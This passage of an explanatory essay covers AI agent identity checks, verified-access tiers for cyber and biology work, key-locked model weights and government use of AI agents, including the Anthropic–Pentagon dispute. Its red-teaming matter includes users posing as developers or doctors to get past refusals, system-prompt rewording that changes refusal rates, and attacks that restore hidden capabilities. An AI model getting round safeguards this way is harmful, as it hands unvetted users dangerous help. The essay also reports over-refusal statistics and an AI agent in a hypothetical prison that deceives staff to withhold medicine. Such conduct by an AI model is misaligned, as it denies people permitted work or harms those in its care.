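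None of this prevents deliberate lending. Chan and colleagues compare it to buying alcohol for minors, since a person can use an ID honestly and then give what it obtained to someone else. They expect the risk to a lender's reputation to discourage some lending. They also warn that stolen or forged IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users, and recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

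When access to a model is resold, the company that runs the model may not know the user. If it sells access to a software firm that sells an app to the clinic, its records show only the software firm. Chan and colleagues suggest that the two companies would have to work together to get the ID to the final user. For accountability, information also has to travel from the user back to the model company, so the software firm should verify its own customers and add a signed link for each. Without those links, the rest of the chain is of little use, because one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it, according to a formal result cited in the *Balkanization* survey. A model company can make these links a condition of sale or forbid resale, but the laboratory's safest response to a missing link is to treat the request as anonymous.

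A person who downloads an openly released model and runs it at home has no company to issue an ID, and can remove any label the software attaches. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service that would issue IDs to such users. It would be modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free website security certificates automatically. The service would help honest users, who might otherwise lose access to services that require an ID.

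For everyone else, only the service the agent is trying to use can enforce the requirement. The laboratory can refuse any request without a credential, whether it comes from a person or a program. But an email provider or a public forum has to admit people without credentials, and an agent can pretend to be one of them. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how fast unidentified users can act instead of shutting them out. An agent that breaks in through a flaw in the laboratory's software bypasses the credential check.

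### Standards and adoption in late 2026

A laboratory could now build most of this system from existing standards, but it would struggle to get every doctor's AI provider to use the same standards. NIST considers companies well placed to start, because OAuth and established methods of issuing software certificates already cover many of their needs. Consumer agents are harder, since a shop or bank has little control over which agent a customer uses. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

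NIST's project is also at an early stage. The draft paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but it is still inviting feedback and has not yet drafted a project description.

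The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed how to identify AI agents at a recent meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the topic came up in two working groups and a separate session on tracing delegation. She found that much of the discussion concerned old, unsolved problems that agents make larger and faster-moving. Many other bodies are also writing AI standards, but in an earlier article, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), she found less duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body.

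Identity organisations have moved faster, and they disagree more about the format than the goal. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name for a donated framework, "Know Your Agent Operating System", which borrows from banking terminology. Payment networks also have an interest, because they need to know whether a cardholder really sent the agent trying to buy something. Visa has introduced a Trusted Agent Protocol, according to the trade publication Forkast.

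The US government has the same difficulty with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the official, Doug Cossa, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying them across its agencies. Forkast also describes a discussion draft from Senator Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents. With a registry, the laboratory could look up an unfamiliar agent in one place, but it would still need the doctor's signature and her licence before releasing the results.

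## How verified status changes what a model will do

Suppose a hospital has hired a security tester to look for weaknesses in its login server, and she has passed her AI provider's identity check. She asks an agent for code that would break into the server. If the agent refuses her just as it would refuse a stranger, the check has achieved nothing. The provider therefore needs some way for the result of the check to change what the model does. There are six main routes, and they differ in how much the model, or the software around it, can know about her:

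| Route | How it works | What the system can know | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the prompt | She types that she is a professional tester | That someone typed it | Whether it is true |
| Status from the operator | The company whose app she uses describes its users to the model | That the operator made the statement | Whether the operator checked anyone |
| Attested flag | The provider's servers look up her account's approval with each request | That the account passed a check and still has its approval | Who is typing, and whether the hospital agreed |
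| Looser filters | The provider relaxes the software that screens her requests | Whatever the flag on her account shows | Whether this particular request is lawful |
| Separate model | She gets a model trained to refuse less | That its users should all have approval | Which user is asking, and for what purpose |
| Key in the weights | A secret file rearranges the model's internal numbers | That someone has the key | Who that is, and whether they should still have it |

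A provider can combine them. OpenAI, for example, uses a flag to decide which filters and models an account can use.

### Claims that nobody has checked

An unverifiable claim of authority can make a model more likely to refuse a request. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a test of four small, downloadable models on requests from five categories of OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. The models refused significantly more often when such a claim preceded the request, though the effect was much weaker in German than in French.

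The researchers suggest that these models already come close to refusing harmless questions about crime, and that a mention of official business is enough to make them refuse. An honest court clerk who explains why she needs an answer may therefore be less likely to get one than a clerk who simply asks. Larger models may react differently. But a liar can type the same words as the clerk, so by Bayes' rule the claim should barely raise or lower the odds that the user is honest.

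Questioning users doesn't help much to verify their identity if the model makes up the questions. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), one model gave its user a technical quiz, graded the answers itself and accepted the user's unsupported claim to be its developer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, assumes that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Claude is supposed to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across the group. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify more latitude on a question about drug doses, but Claude should remember that people also pose as doctors to get around refusals. It should examine requests to unlock something more closely than requests to be more careful. This is roughly the release calculation described earlier, with the model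 estimating the numbers.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions by their source. In the February 2025 version, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and text that a user quotes or attaches has no authority by default. A user therefore can't gain a developer's authority by pasting in a message that looks as if a developer wrote it. These rules don't establish whether the developer's own description of the user is accurate.

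### What an operator can vouch for

An operator is a company that builds a product on someone else's model and gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which users normally don't see. A hospital that runs its own app could check its staff at login and state in the system prompt that every user is a registered nurse. That statement is better evidence than a user's typed claim because the hospital has employment records and a contract with the model's provider.

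An operator's statement that a user is verified can be unreliable, because almost anyone can become an operator. A person who opens an API account can write both the system prompt and the user's message, and can lie in both. A provider should therefore give the statement only as much weight as its knowledge of the operator supports.

System prompts can greatly change how often models refuse requests, even when the prompts contain no proof of anything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. The requests came in matched sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on targets of increasing risk. One set asked for proteins that bind to three different targets: a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin on the US select agent list. With the same neutral system prompt, the share of requests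 refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

The researchers then tried four other system prompts on five models, using 36 of the requests. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. The experiment tested the wording of the system prompt rather than verified credentials, but it suggests that a dishonest operator could get some models to comply with many more requests just by rephrasing the prompt.

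Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals fell under the same safety-policy reason. They take this as a sign that the refusals come from the service around the model rather than from case-by-case reasoning. If they are right, an honest biologist can't reverse a wrongful refusal by explaining herself better. The provider would have to pass her verified status to the part of the service that issues refusals.

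It is harder to say how many of the refusals were wrong. Three models failed to refuse even the 15 requests that the researchers included as ones any model should refuse, so a low refusal rate isn't necessarily good. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions on a measure of how well refusals track risk, and it was no better at catching the riskiest requests. But whether a refusal was a mistake can depend on who was asking, because a laboratory with clearance may work on a toxin that others may not. The requests in the benchmark did not establish who was asking.

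Wrongful refusals are more disruptive when an agent does the work. An agent designing a protein may have to predict a structure, generate a sequence and run a simulation, and a refusal at any step stops the job. In an earlier test that Weidener and colleagues cite, three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

### A flag that the user cannot type

A provider can store the result of an identity check with the account and consult it for each request. In Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity, a developer sends the request from an approved project and sets a separate field to the tier she wants. According to OpenAI, a request to GPT-6.1 Terra that omits the field gets the standard safeguards, even if the organisation has approval and the developer writes "I have Daybreak access" in the prompt.

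Because the flag applies to individual requests, the tester can switch it on for an hour of security work and leave it off while her agent reads email. If an attacker has hidden instructions in one of those emails, the agent still has its usual safeguards.

The flag is still attached to an account or project, so a colleague who borrows the project's key gets the same treatment as the tester. The flag also contains nothing about the hospital. A delegation credential like the one the laboratory required from the doctor's agent could add the target and the dates, but the provider would need a way to check them.

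### Removing the filters may not be enough

In many services, filters outside the model may block a request, or the model itself may decline it because it was trained to refuse such requests. An approved user may have to get past both.

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several software flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each model completed:

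| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

On these requests, removing the filters made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused. Daybreak Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which the test wasn't designed to cover. The test also measures only whether a model complies, not whether the person asking had permission, so a 95% score could reflect very useful help for honest testers or dangerous help for criminals.

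In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user requests a complete program that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Such a program could help a tester check a client's laptops or help a thief take over someone's accounts. The user doesn't mention a client or permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to help, while the other three configurations refused.

A separate model also has drawbacks. The developer must train it, test it and restrict access to it, then repeat much of this work for the next generation. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Its training also made it refuse fewer requests from anyone who gains access, so the developer must rely more on access controls to keep criminals out.

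Anthropic relies more on safeguards around the model, which are the only difference between Fable and Mythos. This difference can have very little effect on permitted work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

Reducing refusals also removes a protection against the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry more risk from both misuse and misalignment, which is when a model pursues something its users don't want. The company encourages Daybreak members to use software that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. Verifying the tester makes it less likely that she wants to harm the hospital, but it doesn't stop her agent from entering the wrong network by mistake.

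### A key that rearranges the model

Filters and flags work only while the provider runs the model. Once the provider publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone can run a copy. Researchers have tried to keep some control by training models to reveal a capability only when the prompt contains a password. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and a few examples can be enough to restore the hidden capability.

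El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, build the access control into the model's weights instead. In their "Tiered Language Models", the key lists which parts of the model to swap with each other. These parts are attention heads (which relate one part of a text to another) and single neurons, and together they make up about 5% of the model. Without the key, the downloaded file runs as an ordinary public model. A user with the key makes the swaps and gets a second model with extra abilities from the same file.

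Swapping the parts of a finished model would simply break it, so the developers have to prepare both arrangements during training. In the first stage, both learn from public text, but only the keyed arrangement can adjust the 5% that the key will move. This leads the public arrangement to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage, the developers freeze the 95% and train the rest on restricted material, using the keyed arrangement. They minimise:

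loss = error on restricted material + β × drift of the public model

Drift is how far the public model's predictions have moved from what they were before this stage, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how heavily it counts. A larger β better preserves the public model's behaviour but leaves the keyed model less free to change.

The researchers tried this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version got no better at it. In a separate run, the keyed version learned to follow instructions, and a judging model preferred its answers more than 85% of the time, compared with about 15% for the public version. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key but none without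 it.

They then attacked the biography model. First they gave an imaginary attacker half of the biographies and retrained the public version on them. The model learned that half perfectly but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Next they tried incomplete keys, which were almost useless until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps. Finally, they looked for traces of the key in the weights. A simple test could partly identify which pieces the key moved, though not how to pair them.

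These results are promising but narrow. Invented biographies are unrelated to each other, so learning half of them gives no clue to the rest. But an attacker might rebuild a dangerous skill by retraining the public model on textbooks and related research, without finding the hidden copy. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only three attacks, have no cryptographic proof of security and don't know whether the method will work in much larger models.

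The method adds modest overhead. With the lightest schedule that worked well, the extra training added about 5% to the computation, and the 180-million-parameter model needed roughly 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one on public text. A key for a 100-billion-parameter model would be about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email.

As tested, the key doesn't identify its holder. If a hundred approved laboratories share a key and it appears on a public forum, nobody can tell from the key which laboratory leaked it, and the developer can't withdraw it from copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The key therefore works best where a few trusted holders need the same lasting permission. It is badly suited to a licence that may lapse next month or to consent for a single test.

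The researchers also built a version with three keys, in which a model learned German, then Turkish, then Spanish. Each tier includes the ones below it, and a single scale like this doesn't fit professional licences.

### Cybersecurity programmes in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both now let verified people and organisations apply for fewer restrictions on security work:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it offers |
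|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with a further approval | The latest specialised model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking of vulnerabilities |
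| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and development of attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk testing of systems such as power grids |

An independent tester can therefore get Daybreak Blue but can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless an organisation has Red approval and switches it on. OpenAI probably tightened access because the models had become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

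Approval doesn't change the model's behaviour until someone enables the access. An organisation's administrator chooses which people or projects get access, and the tester may then have to turn on a switch in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Even then, some filters remain and the model can still refuse.

To join as an individual, the tester must show a government ID to Persona, the firm that also checks IDs for Anthropic. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of her device. From 1 September 2026, OpenAI required individual members to log in with a passkey on a physical security key, though existing members had until 1 October, according to its help page. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. If she loses her key and all her other ways of signing in, she may lose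 the account permanently.

This makes an account much harder to steal, but it can't correct a mistake made at enrolment. OpenAI recently found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Its help page doesn't give the number of accounts or explain the fault.

By early September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) put membership at thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

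Anthropic started with a much shorter list. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Mythos Preview would go to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company added 150 organisations in 15 countries in June, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Membership thus depended on both whether Anthropic trusted an organisation and how much damage its weaknesses could cause.

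The June nationality order then interrupted access. In August, Anthropic began offering some of the model's results to customers who couldn't use the model itself. A company could have Mythos 5 scan its software and suggest repairs, but could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. For a hospital that only wants its software fixed, this arrangement may be better than a verified account, because the hospital gets the repair and the provider doesn't have to trust everyone on the hospital's staff with a tool for breaking into systems.

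Since 6 October, Anthropic has accepted applications for three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the evidence required, which becomes more demanding with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access must pass the company's usual identity check and describe the work. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation that applies for Red Team Access must have been registered as a business for at least a year, employ two testers with suitable certificates, and supply a recent client reference, redacted contract or report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

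The company aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Members must normally let the company keep their data so it can look for misuse. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

### Biology has fewer places

Access programmes for biology remain more selective. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026 with customers such as Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that organisations had to do legitimate research aimed at improving human health and have strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Request access* limits the model to eligible institutions, so scientists outside them can't get access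 with only their qualifications and proof of identity. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related scheme that sponsors access for trusted developers of tools against biological threats.

In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions, leaving researchers with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos and had enrolled the first participants. Vetted researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

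Approval for cybersecurity doesn't affect Anthropic's biology safeguards. The company thus matches each check to the restriction it lifts, instead of ranking all users on one scale.

Better filters, like identity checks, can reduce wrongful refusals. When Fable's safeguards detect a risky biology question, they pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, with the largest benefits for everyday questions such as what a blood result means. Anthropic did this without learning anything new about its users. Patients should be able to ask what a cholesterol test means without proving who they are, and a better filter makes that possible.

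In cybersecurity, harmless and dangerous requests are harder to tell apart from their text. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. These complaints explain why companies offer verified access, but they don't show how often the new tiers solve the problem. Membership totals and completion rates also don't show how often an approved user commits a crime.

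### An approved account is not the owner's consent

OpenAI and Anthropic run these programmes as company policy, and no law entitles a competent tester to join. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. At OpenAI, support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. A statute that made access to an AI agent depend on such a decision would give a private company some of a licensing board's power, without the hearing that a board would normally hold.

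Approval doesn't replace the hospital's consent either. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

Anthropic asks in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance. This is a sensible requirement, and a false confirmation gives Anthropic a reason to end access. But the model can't tell from a promise made at enrolment whether the hospital agreed to tonight's test, or whether the agreement covers the server with the patient records. To check that, it would need a signed certificate from the hospital, like the one suggested earlier for network tests.

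The gap is wider when a firm works for clients, because one organisation holds the account and another owns the network. Anthropic requires member firms to get a separate approval for each security service they sell. It therefore knows what kind of work a firm does, but the firm still has to obtain each client's consent.

### Thousands of members or a few dozen

The argument for broad access is that attackers don't only target famous companies. A rural water utility may run old software and employ no security specialist. If only large firms get the best tools, the utility stays exposed while criminals improve. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, objecting to anyone "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority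 for groups such as utilities, local governments and community banks.

A short list also gives a lot of power to the company that draws it up. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large firms can afford to lobby, and once they have access they may gain an advantage over competitors that would have passed the same security checks. Published criteria and an open application form make this less likely.

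One argument for a short list is that when a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, the makers of operating systems and browsers can use a head start to repair them before criminals have similar tools. A repair to a browser protects everyone who uses it, including a water utility, so fifty well-chosen members might provide much of the benefit of 5,000. Small organisations may also be worse at protecting their accounts, and some would have nobody with time to act on what the model found.

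A larger membership also makes a first leak more likely. If each member had an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, a group of 200, about the size of Anthropic's list in June, would have an 18% chance of at least one leak in a year. With 2,000 members, the number of organisations and workspaces that OpenAI reported in September, the chance would be 86%.

Whether the number of verified members matters depends on what an attacker among them could do. If each misuse causes a separate and limited loss, ten times as many similar members will produce roughly ten times the harm and ten times the benefit, so size alone is no reason to refuse them. But if a single intrusion could lead to an attack on every hospital that runs the same software, the first intrusion causes most of the harm, and it makes sense to keep the list of verified members short, at least until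 the software has been repaired.

This also explains why a list should be able to grow. As software makers fix the flaws and other models catch up, keeping a capability from an honest tester prevents less harm. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a starting point and has since opened its lowest tier to individuals. OpenAI, which began with the broader plan, now keeps its most capable specialised model for organisations that pass an additional review. Both companies now have a broad lower tier and a much narrower upper one, but they still disagree about how much to reserve for the upper tier.

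## Government principals: well identified but hard to hold to account

A defence ministry could pass any identity check an AI provider might set. Its address is public, statutes define its powers, and its staff have undergone background checks that few companies could match. If providers let the best-identified principals unlock the most, government agencies would rank at or near the top. But the law shields officials from many of the penalties a private person would face for the same act, so knowing who gave an order may do little to deter an illegal one.

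### What an official can lose

An American official who violates someone's rights can face prosecution under two federal statutes, and in extreme cases the penalty is death. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of prosecution "a very powerful check" on the president's subordinates.

Lawsuits are a weaker threat to government officials. Qualified immunity protects an official from damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. When a federal employee commits an ordinary civil wrong at work, a statute generally makes the United States the defendant instead. The Supreme Court has also narrowed the main way to sue federal officials for violating the Constitution. When a police officer loses a case, the employer nearly always pays (indemnification).

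Even the threat of prosecution may not deter federal officials. Federal prosecutors belong to the same executive branch as the officials they would charge, and the president can pardon federal crimes, though not state ones. An official who breaks federal law on the president's orders can therefore hope that the president will pardon them. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for at least some official acts.

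The earlier deterrence model can be adapted to a damages claim against an official:

expected loss = p × c × (1 − g) × D

Here p is the chance that the victim can identify the official, c is the chance that the claim then succeeds despite immunity, D is the damages, and g is the share of them that the government pays. Suppose an official causes $100,000 of harm and everyone knows who did it, so p is 1. If the claim has a 20% chance of success and the government would pay 95% of the damages, the official expects to lose $1,000. That is less than the $1,500 that the anonymous data thief in the earlier example expected to lose, with a 5% chance of being caught. These figures are invented, but in any case like this, better identification can't increase the official's expected loss, because it only raises p, which is already 1.

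Indemnification helps victims, who can collect from a government even when the official has no money, but it weakens the deterrent for the official. A provider that asks only whether a principal is "accountable" could easily miss the difference between compensating victims and deterring officials.

### Why government agents need the strictest design

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designing AI to follow the law matters most in government, partly because lawsuits restrain government so poorly. The law relies heavily on government employees to keep it in check. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander-in-chief, and civil servants have some right to refuse, though its extent is unclear. A leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some may refuse.

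An AI henchman would remove this obstacle. It has no career to lose and cannot go to prison, so if immunity or a likely pardon protects its principal, the AI has little reason to obey the law.

An example in the article shows how a victim can know exactly who caused an injury and still have no remedy. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful inmate, whose eyesight is permanently damaged. The state is immune from suit, but the inmate can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the inmate can't sue the agent, because it is not a "person" under the statute. The medical staff aren't liable either, because the agent deceived them, so the state has no employee's damages to pay.

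O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from certain government roles unless the agents are demonstrably law-following. They are sceptical of banning AI agents from government altogether, because citizens would lose better services and regulators may need AI to supervise other AI. They also expect that foreign rivals would use them anyway.

A scale based on identity alone would therefore give the most power to the principals whom liability deters least. Their misuse could also be the worst, since a government's agents might search tax records, issue subpoenas or fly armed drones. Credentials are also a weaker check on governments than on doctors. A government can create an office, appoint someone to it and sign the credential that proves the appointment, while a doctor can't issue her own medical licence.

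### The case for deferring to officials

Officials have legal powers that other people lack. Police with a warrant may search a house that a neighbour could not legally enter. An undercover officer may buy heroin to build a case against a dealer, and a soldier may kill an enemy combatant. An agent that treated all of them like ordinary members of the public would misjudge the law and refuse lawful, sometimes urgent work.

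Similarly, in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. This was a good reason to take an agency's status into account.

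Governments also answer for their conduct in ways that private principals do not. Voters can remove them, Congress can cut an agency's budget or impeach its head, and a court can strike down a policy without ordering any official to pay damages. Immunity also protects officers who act in good faith, since one who could lose her house over an honest mistake might hesitate to make a necessary arrest.

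There is also the question of who should decide, since nobody elected the company that trained the model. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable to the president and the public. The institute, a think tank that backed the government in the case described below, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. An officer may also have classified information showing that a suspicious order is lawful, and a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths.

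This argument is strong against a model that refuses lawful orders because its developer dislikes them. It is weaker against refusing illegal orders, because no official has the legal power to give one, so the refusal takes no authority away from elected government. But an agent will sometimes mistake a lawful order for an illegal one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over a closely related problem. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining bans were on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a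 strike by itself.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI made surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

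The department maintained that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

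On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The court noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. The challenges to the two designations went to different courts, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the Washington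 case.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks both orders and the designation under Section 3252 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend the designation under Section 4713 |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one |
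| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and violated Section 3252. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held instead that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

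The statutes' wording partly explains the difference. Section 3252 covers sabotage by an "adversary", which the California court took to mean covert acts rather than an open disagreement about a contract. Section 4713 covers similar risks from "any person".

The judges also read the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that its use in a military operation abroad had caused a dispute. The department could therefore doubt that Claude would work when needed. The California court stressed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

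Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented in Washington (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic has asked the court to revisit the ruling, which it argues exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

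### Illegal, or only against the contract

Anthropic's lawsuits asked whether the government could exclude and punish the company. They did not ask whether either of the contested uses was legal. Since the department wanted only lawful uses, its own terms would also have ruled out anything illegal. Some hypothetical cases show where the two sides' terms differed:

| Use | US law | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic's terms |
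|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting thousands of Americans' calls without the court orders that the law requires | Illegal | Barred | Barred |
| Profiling millions of Americans with data bought from brokers | Partly unsettled | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Barred as mass surveillance |
| A weapon that selects and attacks enemy soldiers without a human decision | Not banned as such, but the law of war applies | Allowed | Barred |
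| Using that weapon to attack civilians deliberately | War crime | Barred | Barred |

The real disagreement was therefore about conduct that only the contract clearly prohibited. An agent designed only to follow the law would have no clear reason to refuse the attack on enemy soldiers. Anthropic's bans were company policy, so the objection that a private firm was making a public decision applies more strongly to them than to a refusal that a statute required.

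The bans also depended on the department keeping its word. The California court described them as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department was using the model. Knowing who its customer was didn't help Anthropic find out whether the customer was complying.

### Warrants, second approvals and records

Unlike a badge, a warrant shows that someone outside the police approved the search. An officer swears to the facts, and a judge decides whether they justify searching a particular place for particular things. An agent could treat a digitally signed warrant much like the delegation credential described earlier, checking the court's signature and refusing to search anything the warrant doesn't list. The protection is imperfect because the judge usually hears only the officer's side, and the officer may lie.

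Warrants also take time, so the law makes exceptions for emergencies, and criminals exploit those exceptions. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police and sent forged emergency requests, as Bloomberg reported the following year. An agent could allow a narrow emergency act and automatically notify a court, which would at least expose a false claim quickly. Similarly, under US intelligence law the attorney general can authorise some emergency surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days.

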